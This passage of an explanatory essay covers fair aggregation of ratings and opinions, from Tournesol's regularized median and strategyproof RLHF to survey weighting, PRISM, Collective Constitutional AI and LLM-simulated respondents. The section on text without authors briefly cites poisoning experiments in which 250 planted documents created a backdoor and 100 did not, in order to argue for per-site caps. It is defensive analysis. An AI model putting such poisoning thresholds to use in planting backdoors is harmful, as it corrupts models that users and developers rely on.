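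The median, or middle rating, ignores how extreme the highest and lowest ratings are. It works well when most raters are honest, but a sole rater controls it completely. It can also be unstable in a large, divided group. Suppose 1,000 people rate a video 0 and 1,000 rate it 10. Any number from 0 to 10 is then a median, and Allouah and colleagues use the one closest to zero. One more rating of 10 would move the median from 0 to 10.

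### The regularized median

To bound each person's influence, Allouah and colleagues add a pull towards zero, which stands for a neutral score. Their regularized median is the number *z* that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_i |z - x_i|$$

where $x_i$ is person *i*'s rating. The sum on its own would give the ordinary median. The first term makes it costly to move away from zero without enough support.

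It helps to picture the score as a bead on a wire. Each rater pulls the bead towards their own rating with a force of 1, whether that rating is near or far away. A spring pulls it back towards zero with a force of *z*/*L*. The bead stops where the forces balance. Unless it has reached someone's rating, this is at

$$z = L \times (\text{ratings above } z - \text{ratings below } z)$$

With *L* = 1, a single rating of 10 pulls the score up to 1, where the spring pulls back with an equal force. Five such ratings pull it to 5. Twelve are strong enough to pull it to 12, but the score stops at 10 because all twelve ratings are 10.

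| Ratings | Mean | Median | Regularized median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Five of 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Twelve of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Three of 10, one of −10 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Ten of 10, ten of −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eleven of 10, ten of −10 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 |

The proof that no rater can move the score by more than *L* uses the same picture. Removing a rater changes the total force by at most 1. The spring's force changes by 1 for every distance *L*, so the bead moves at most *L* before the forces balance again.

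This protection makes new and obscure items look mediocre. A score near zero can mean that raters were indifferent, that they disagreed or that there were few of them, so a website should also show the number of ratings. A smaller *L* gives better protection, but an item then needs more ratings to reach a high score. With *L* = 0.1, an item would need 100 ratings of 10 to score 10.

### Tournesol

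Tournesol is a nonprofit project that uses these ideas to recommend YouTube videos. Volunteers compare pairs of videos, and a version of the Bradley-Terry model turns each volunteer's choices into scores. The software then puts everyone's scores on a common scale and combines them with a method related to the regularized median.

The common scale matters because people use scores differently. One person may give almost everything a 9, while another saves 9 for a favourite. Allouah and colleagues designed a procedure called Mehestan to correct for this. It first stretches each person's scores to run from 0 to 1. It then uses items that two people have both rated to estimate how much to stretch and shift one person's scores to match the other's. Finally, it takes a regularized median of the adjusted scores for each item. A dishonest rater could also distort other people's scales, so Mehestan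 limits each rater's influence to *L*/7 at every step, which keeps the total effect below *L*.

The researchers tested Mehestan on 150 simulated raters and 300 items. In the test with malicious raters, the malicious ones rated every item and the honest ones rated about 8%. Setting *L* to 0.1 gave more accurate results than having no limit, and reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest. When ratings were very sparse, a simpler method did better because too few people had rated the same items.

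The honest raters in this test all had the same underlying opinion and differed only in how they used the scale. The test therefore shows that Mehestan can recover a consensus, but not how well it handles honest disagreement. Allouah and colleagues suspect that no method with bounded influence can always recover an opinion that only a majority shares.

Even for a consensus, the mathematical guarantee requires many raters. If four items have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and *L* is 0.1, more than 1,280 people must rate each item. Fewer may be enough in practice, but many videos will never have nearly that many raters.

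### Ratings that people have no reason to fake

People may still misreport their opinions when their influence is limited. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their opinion. The mean is not strategyproof. Suppose two people rate a video 2 and 4, and a third thinks it deserves 6. If the third person rates it 6, the mean is 4, but they can raise the mean to the 6 they want by rating it 12.

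With the median, the third person gains nothing by exaggerating, since the middle rating is 4 whether they answer 6 or 12. An answer below 4 would only move the result further from what they want. The regularized median has the same property for a single item, because exaggerating can't increase a rater's pull on the result. Allouah and colleagues have not proved this for the whole of Mehestan, where a person's ratings also affect the common scale.

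The guarantee breaks down when people vote on several questions at once. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) studies a version of the median for such votes, which picks the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's answers. In a simple example, an honest voter ends up about 15% further from their preferred result than if they had lied, and in rare cases the difference can be far larger. Liars do best by moving their answers towards whichever question already divides people most. If others do the same, that question could dominate the vote.

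### What honesty costs when training assistants

Preference ratings for AI assistants involve many qualities at once, so raters can gain by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and two answers that differ in two qualities, here called detail and warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 for both, while answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for warmth. The first rater values only detail, and the second only warmth.

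If both raters are honest, A wins with a total value of 1, compared with 0.75 for B. But the first rater can pretend to dislike warmth by choosing colder answers in other comparisons. A then appears to be worth nothing to that rater, so its total drops to 0.5 and B wins. The lie raises the first rater's real benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts the second's from 0.5 to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one dishonest rater can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove a limit on strategyproof methods, in which no rater can gain by lying. In the worst case, such a method with *k* raters achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit, or 2.5% for 40 raters.

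The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. Following one rater fails when everyone else disagrees with that rater, and choosing between two fixed options fails when both are poor. More data does not help. This is a worst case, though, and a strategyproof method could do much better when raters mostly agree.

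The researchers then propose a compromise. Their method estimates how much each rater values each quality, takes the median across raters for each quality separately, and makes cautious assumptions where data is scarce. Raters then gain almost nothing by lying, provided the developer can adjust each quality of the assistant without changing the others. That is a strong assumption, since a more detailed answer is usually longer.

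If there are *d* qualities and each of *k* raters makes *n* comparisons, the shortfall from the best possible result is at most roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

This leaves out constants, slowly growing terms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible answers. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. A developer who doubled the number of raters would need four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the second term constant. The guarantee therefore suits a small panel of raters who each make many comparisons better than a large group who each rate one answer. It also applies only to a simplified mathematical model of training, and Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test it on a real assistant.

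Strategic feedback is still an open research problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists vulnerability to manipulation among the weaknesses that current training methods inherit from voting.

### Copies can replace extra votes

Even with limits on raters, people can also influence a ranking by choosing which answers the raters compare. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard reward model, given unlimited data and complete freedom in scoring, would rank answers by how often they beat a randomly chosen rival. An answer's rank therefore depends on which rivals it is compared with.

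Suppose three of five raters prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 40%. Then a third answer is added: C, a slightly worse copy of B that everyone ranks just below B. A still wins 60% against each rival, but B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. B now ranks first, though no rater has changed their mind and all raters have equal weight.

One contributor can count too much by accident, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Developers can easily remove exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to find.

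### Fake accounts

A limit per person is usually a limit per account, and one person can open many accounts. Suppose the forum counts one item per account, and the newcomer opens 240 accounts instead of posting 240 items from one. Apparent support falls 19 points, from 50% to 31%, compared with the 12-point drop that 240 posts caused without a cap. The drop is larger because the cap reduces the honest members' 1,000 items to 400, so each fake vote makes up a larger share of the total.

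Bounded influence has the same weakness, since *F* accounts can move a score by *F* × *L*. Allouah and colleagues cite a report that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years. A limit still helps if an account is harder to create than a post, for example because it needs a verified phone number.

Tournesol gives an account more voting rights if its email address comes from a domain where creating many accounts is difficult, or if trusted contributors vouch for it. The regularized median works with fractions of a vote, so an account with a tenth of a vote can move a score by at most *L*/10. These checks on accounts also make it harder to contribute for people who have good reasons to stay anonymous or who lack an email address from such a domain.

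### Text without authors, and the loss of experts

Most web pages do not reliably identify their author, so a developer could limit the amount of text from each website instead. This would treat a newspaper with hundreds of writers like a blog with one, and it would miss someone who publishes on twenty sites. It could still stop some attackers. In the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents created a backdoor but 100 did not, so a limit of 100 documents per website would stop an attacker with one website, though not one with three.

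Caps are more practical where a site records who wrote what, as Wikipedia does with its public history of every edit. A developer who knew no Scots could have excluded most of the American teenager's 20,000 articles by limiting each author of the Scots edition to 500.

The same rule would have excluded a fluent speaker who had written 20,000 good articles. A project that can measure skill, as Space Warps did, can avoid this by weighting contributors by skill instead. A cap on political opinions discards less expertise because there is less to measure. Even there, limits can keep some useful posts out of a feed, as they did in the Bluesky experiment.

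### Should people who care more count more?

Equal weights are also open to the moral objection that they ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose 90 people slightly prefer that a park close early, and ten night-shift workers have nowhere else to exercise. If each person had one vote, the park would close early, although this might do more harm than good. Someone who writes forty posts about a subject probably cares about it more than someone who writes one, so perhaps weighting contributors by activity gives strong feelings the influence they deserve.

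How much someone posts is a poor measure of how strongly they feel, because it also depends on their free time, whether they enjoy posting and whether they have a script to do it for them. Since an extra post takes so little effort, people who care slightly more can end up with far more influence.

Quadratic voting is a more careful attempt to count how much people care. Everyone gets the same number of credits to spend across many issues, and *n* votes on one issue cost $n^2$ credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The *n*th vote costs

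$$n^2 - (n-1)^2 = 2n - 1$$

A person should keep buying votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to them. Someone who values each vote at 9 credits buys five, and someone who values each at 19 buys ten, so votes rise roughly in proportion to how much a person cares. If every vote instead cost a flat 10 credits, which is closer to how an open forum works, the first person would buy none and the second would spend all their credits.

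With 100 credits each, a person who cares about only one issue can cast ten votes on it, while someone who divides their credits equally among 25 issues casts two votes on each. The zealous voter has five times the influence on that issue, a much smaller gap than forty posts against one. Casting extra votes on one issue also leaves a person with fewer credits for others, whereas a forum post uses up nothing the author needs elsewhere on the site.

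Under the same square-root rule, each heavy poster's four items in the forum would count as two votes, so apparent support would be 56.7%, the same as with a cap of two. The newcomer's 240 items would count as about 15 votes and lower apparent support to 55.2%. The rule is a compromise between equal weights and activity weighting, but it lacks the fixed budget that makes quadratic voting fair.

Quadratic voting is especially vulnerable to fake accounts. One account needs 10,000 credits to cast 100 votes on an issue, but 100 accounts can cast the same number with one credit each. People can also coordinate by agreeing to spend credits on one another's causes.

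The argument from intensity makes sense when a group is deciding what to do. It does not apply to a survey of how many people hold a view, where 38% is the right answer for the forum however strongly anyone feels. Nor does it apply to questions of fact, because arguing about a vaccine does not change how safe it is. Even for decisions, posts are a poor substitute for votes, because some of the 600 members who never post may care a great deal but think arguing with strangers is not worth it.

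## Correcting for the people who did not contribute

Even with a cap of one item per person, the forum's apparent support is 50%, although only 38% of its members hold the view. Limiting heavy contributors can't show what the 600 silent members think. An analyst has to ask them or estimate their opinions from people who resemble them.

### Weighting groups to their true size

Poststratification reweights a sample so that its groups have the same shares as in the population. For the forum, it works like this:

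1. Divide the members into groups of known size. Heavy posters are 20% of members and everyone else is 80%.
2. Count each contributor once, and find the support within each group. It is 70% among heavy posters and 30% among the light posters, the only members of the second group who post.
3. Multiply each group's support by its share of the membership, and add the results: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%.

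Inverse-probability weighting starts from individuals instead. Each contributor gets a weight of 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that someone like them contributes. All heavy posters post, so their weight is 1. Only 200 of the other 800 members post, so *p* is 1/4 and each light poster gets a weight of 4, standing in for three silent members as well as themselves. The estimate is

$$\frac{(140 \times 1) + (60 \times 4)}{(200 \times 1) + (200 \times 4)} = \frac{380}{1{,}000} = 38\%$$

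The two methods give the same result here because they use the same groups. With inverse-probability weighting, an analyst can also estimate *p* from many characteristics at once, such as age, education and years on the forum. Dividing people into groups by all of these would leave many groups empty.

Both methods get the right answer only because the silent members happen to support the view at the same 30% rate as the light posters. Suppose only 20% of the silent members support it. The forum then has 140 + 60 + 120 = 320 supporters, or 32%. The posts are unchanged, so both methods still give 38%.

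These corrections assume that within each group, people who don't post resemble those who do. Nobody can test this from the posts alone. Using smaller groups can make the assumption more plausible, but not if people stay silent because of their opinions, for example because they expect abuse for them.

### The price of large weights

Weighting also adds random error. By Kish's formula, the forum's 400 contributors have an effective sample size of about 294 after weighting. Activity weighting gives the same number because it also uses a four-to-one ratio, but in favour of the heavy posters rather than the light ones.

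Weighted estimates become much less reliable when a few people have to represent many. Suppose that only 10 of the 800 less active members had posted. Each would get a weight of 80, and the estimate from all 210 contributors would be about as precise as one from 16 equally weighted people. If one of the ten changed their mind, the estimate would move by 8 points. A fake account that passed for a less active member and supported the view would raise it by about 5 points.

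The typical error would be about 12 points, which is still better than counting the 210 people equally. That would put support at 68%, 30 points too high. Analysts often compromise by capping the largest weights. A cap of 20 would make the estimate steadier, but it would average around 50%, about 12 points too high.

### A small correlation in a large sample

When each person appears in the data once or not at all, the identity behind the forum example takes a form made famous by Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*:

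$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between responding and holding the opinion, *f* is the share of the population in the sample, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of opinion. With one vote per contributor, the forum has an *f* of 0.4, a $\sigma$ of about 0.49 and a $\rho$ of about 0.20, which gives the 12-point error.

Random sampling keeps $\rho$ tiny, at around one divided by the square root of the population. When people decide for themselves whether to respond, $\rho$ need not shrink as the population grows. The sample is then worth a random sample of roughly

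$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.05 and half the population responds, the responses are no more accurate than 400 from people chosen at random. In the American electorate of 2016, half the population was about 115 million people.

More responses do not reduce the error if the new respondents arrive in the same way as the old ones. The square root in the formula shrinks as $f$ grows, but the average stays the same, so $\rho$ rises to cancel the gain. The conventional margin of error still shrinks, because it measures only random variation, so the same wrong answer looks more certain.

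Everyone in a sample has responded, so researchers cannot tell from the sample alone how responding relates to opinion. Measuring this requires an outside benchmark, which surveys rarely have.

### Three surveys of vaccination

The US COVID-19 vaccination campaign provided such a benchmark because officials counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared estimates from three surveys with the official share of adults who had received a first dose.

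| Survey | Responses | How it reached people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations on Facebook | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | Texts and emails | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | Panel recruited by post | 4.2 points |

The Facebook survey's conventional margin of error was only about a quarter of a percentage point. In April 2021, its 250,000 weekly responses were worth fewer than 10 from a random sample. The small Axios–Ipsos survey had much wider margins of error, which included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

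All three teams had weighted their data. The Facebook survey's weights did not account for education or race, and people with no education beyond high school made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of adults. This omission can't fully explain the errors, because the Census Bureau weighted by both and its survey was still 14 points too high. Vaccinated people were probably more willing to respond than unvaccinated people of the same education and race. Weighting had failed to correct the same kind of error on the forum.

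Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave by age and gender alone, as the Facebook survey did, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey at the time. Ipsos had recruited its panel from postal addresses and lent tablets to people without internet access. But a small sample does not guarantee accuracy, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys also missed the official figure.

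The Facebook survey's operators accept that it overestimated vaccination. But in *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) argue that they designed it to detect changes and compare places. They calculate that it ranked the states by vaccination rate about as well as a random sample of nearly 4,000 people would have in late March 2021, and as well as one of 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. They also point out that Meng's correlation reflects other errors, such as people misreporting whether they had been vaccinated.

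A large, biased survey can rank states well if the bias is similar in all of them, because it cancels out when they are compared. It can measure change over time accurately only if the bias stays constant. This survey's national error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated how fast vaccination was spreading.

### Asking people who would not have volunteered

Suppose the forum's administrators choose 100 of the 600 silent members at random, and all 100 answer. If 20 of them support the view, the administrators can estimate that 120 silent members do, and that total support is 32%. The typical error would be about 2 points. The 100 answers correct a mistake that the administrators could not have found by reweighting the 1,000 posts. In practice some people would not reply, and if their views differed from those of the people who did, the estimate would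 still be biased, though by less.

Some AI researchers now recruit a broad range of raters instead of relying on a few dozen contractors or whoever volunteers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They set quotas so that countries with many online workers would not dominate, and matched their British and American samples to census figures. They asked each person for six conversations, so that the most enthusiastic participants would not count for much more than the rest. Participants chose their own topics, rated answers from up to four models on a sliding scale, and continued with the model they liked best. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

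The researchers tested how the choice of raters would affect which existing model a developer picked, without training a model on these ratings. They repeatedly drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the American sample, let each group pick its favourite model, and looked at how everyone else had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. All-male groups tended to pick models that suited other people less well.

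Groups of 100 white people picked models that did slightly better for the population as a whole than the models that representative groups picked, but worse for people who were not white. Even perfect sampling would not have produced a model that suited everyone. When people saw the most popular model alongside three others, they chose it at most 45% of the time.

PRISM's participants were still English-speaking online workers, and more of them were white, Western and educated than the world's population.

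### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Developers can also ask the public for rules instead of ratings. Anthropic trains its models partly on written principles, which it calls a constitution. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on proposed principles and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the organisers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and rules they could not train a model to follow.

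The organisers did not simply choose the most popular statements. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement *s* by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

$$\text{score}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 1}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 2})$$

Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to pass. Suppose the groups contain 700 and 300 people. If everyone in the first group and 60% of the second support a statement, it has 88% support overall but scores only 0.60 and fails. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. This is a form of bridging, which Community Notes also uses.

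*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly right, because the formula protects only groups that the software can detect, so a minority spread across both groups has no veto.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one written by Anthropic. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one emphasised objectivity and accessibility for disabled people more. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, and did equally well in mathematics and language. Human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless the two models were.

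The model shaped by public input gave political answers that matched Americans' opinions slightly less well than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 points for every political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. None of the tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. The organisers had also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, so those people still did not contribute.

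### Choices that nobody offers

Even a representative group of raters can only choose among the answers it sees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta researchers, surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. The researchers had selected three of the four answers to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning.

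People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, their answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers separately, usually none of them was traditional. A religious rater would have had to choose among four secular answers, and a reward model would have learned nothing about what that rater wanted.

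To fix this, the researchers asked a model to write all four answers at once and make them represent diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. In experiments based on PRISM, all four training methods they tried became better at teaching a model to express traditional values and the other values they tested. One model prompted this way gave better training data than 21 models answering independently.

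Community Alignment, an open dataset built with the technique, contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The training experiments show the benefit of offering varied answers, but they do not show how much recruiting a wider range of people helps on its own.

### Juries of predicted raters

A developer who already has labels can rebalance them without recruiting more annotators. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that learns to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. The user specifies a jury, such as six men and six women with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. The system picks annotators who match, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with other matching annotators and takes the median of the averages.

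The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people in the original dataset. Using them changed 14% of the classifications. Predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone.

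The 14% figure measures how many decisions changed, not how many improved, because there was no correct answer for the jurors to find. Multiplying a group's share by 31.5 also means that a few annotators represent many people, which increases random error, as any large weight does. The verdict can also be influenced by whoever chooses the jury.

### Letting silent people choose a proxy

In theory, people who don't vote could correct the result by lending their votes to those who do. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) studies a system in which each non-voter's weight goes to the active voter with the closest views.

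Suppose a population's views are spread evenly from 0 to 10, but only three people vote, at 1, 2 and 6. The median vote is 2, although the population's median is 5. With proxies, everyone above 4 backs the voter at 6, who is closest to them. That voter then holds 60% of the weight, so the weighted median is 6 and the error falls from 3 to 1.

Cohensius and colleagues prove that the weighted median is always the active voter closest to the population's true median. Proxies therefore never make a median worse, even if the active voters are unrepresentative. But if every active voter is at 8 or above, the result cannot be below 8. For the mean, proxies help on average if the active voters are a random sample. When people vote on many yes-or-no questions at once, most of the weight can end up with one person. This concentration helps mainly when few people vote or opinions are very divided.

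If true support on the forum were 32%, proxies would give that figure, because the 120 silent supporters would choose supporters and the other 480 silent members would choose opponents. Weighting failed there because it used no information from the silent members, and their choice of proxies supplies some. But people who never post may not bother to choose, or may choose badly. Kling and colleagues found that members of the German Pirate Party had agreed with their chosen delegates only somewhat more often than random pairs of members agreed.

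### Simulating the missing people

Instead of surveying people who never post, a researcher can describe one, such as a 60-year-old farmer, and ask a language model how that person would answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested this with four models on real answers from an American survey and a survey of 63 countries. It compared the models with simple predictors, such as a table of the most common answer among people with the same characteristics.

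The models reproduced overall averages reasonably well but predicted individuals poorly. They did no better than the table on American attitudes, and were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best simple predictor on the international survey. They also stereotyped people. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' actual confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. These models are no longer the strongest available, but the larger ones stereotyped at least as much as the smallest.

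Like poststratification, simulation assumes that people who did not contribute resemble others in their group. It also exaggerates how much the groups differ. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) warns that synthetic answers may distort minority views and must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions.

Filling in a skipped question should be easier than inventing a whole person. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, removed half of the answers to each question they studied and compared ways of replacing them. They then estimated how each opinion was related to political ideology. A good method's 95% confidence intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time:

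| Method | Answers missing at random | Missing because of the answer itself |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out incomplete responses | 95.7% | 88.6% |
| Standard statistical method | 95.7% | 88.4% |
| Language model shown 10 similar people | 90.7% | 88.9% |
| Language model shown no examples | 76.3% | 77.8% |

The last column most closely matches people keeping quiet because of their views, and the language model had no real advantage over the standard method there. The test was also an easy one, because the relationship between two answers can stay accurate despite missing answers that would badly bias a simple percentage. This is why leaving people out did so well.

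Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, explain that generating more simulated answers shows more precisely what the model would answer, but doesn't bring that any closer to what people would answer. Giving the model more information about each person does improve its predictions. They report a study by Park and colleagues of 1,052 Americans, in which a model predicted 60.4% of survey answers correctly from demographic details and 72.8% when it also had the person's interview and answers to other surveys. People repeated their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. But this method depends on people giving interviews, so it can't be used for those who stay silent.

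The safest use of simulation combines it with a random sample of real people. The estimate is

$$\bar{y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\left(\bar{m}_{\text{everyone}} - \bar{m}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average real answer, $\bar{m}$ is the model's average prediction, and $\lambda$ controls how much the predictions count. Suppose 32 of 100 randomly chosen forum members support the view. If the model predicts 47% support among those 100 and 45% among all members, the sample may lean slightly towards the view by chance. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the estimate becomes 31%. The model's large overestimate does no harm, because it appears in both predictions and cancels out.

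The gains so far are modest. Hou and Wang report that, in a survey about diet, Krsteski and colleagues used a well-chosen $\lambda$ to make every 100 real answers as informative as about 114. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, adding the simulated answers made the estimates less precise than using the real answers alone.
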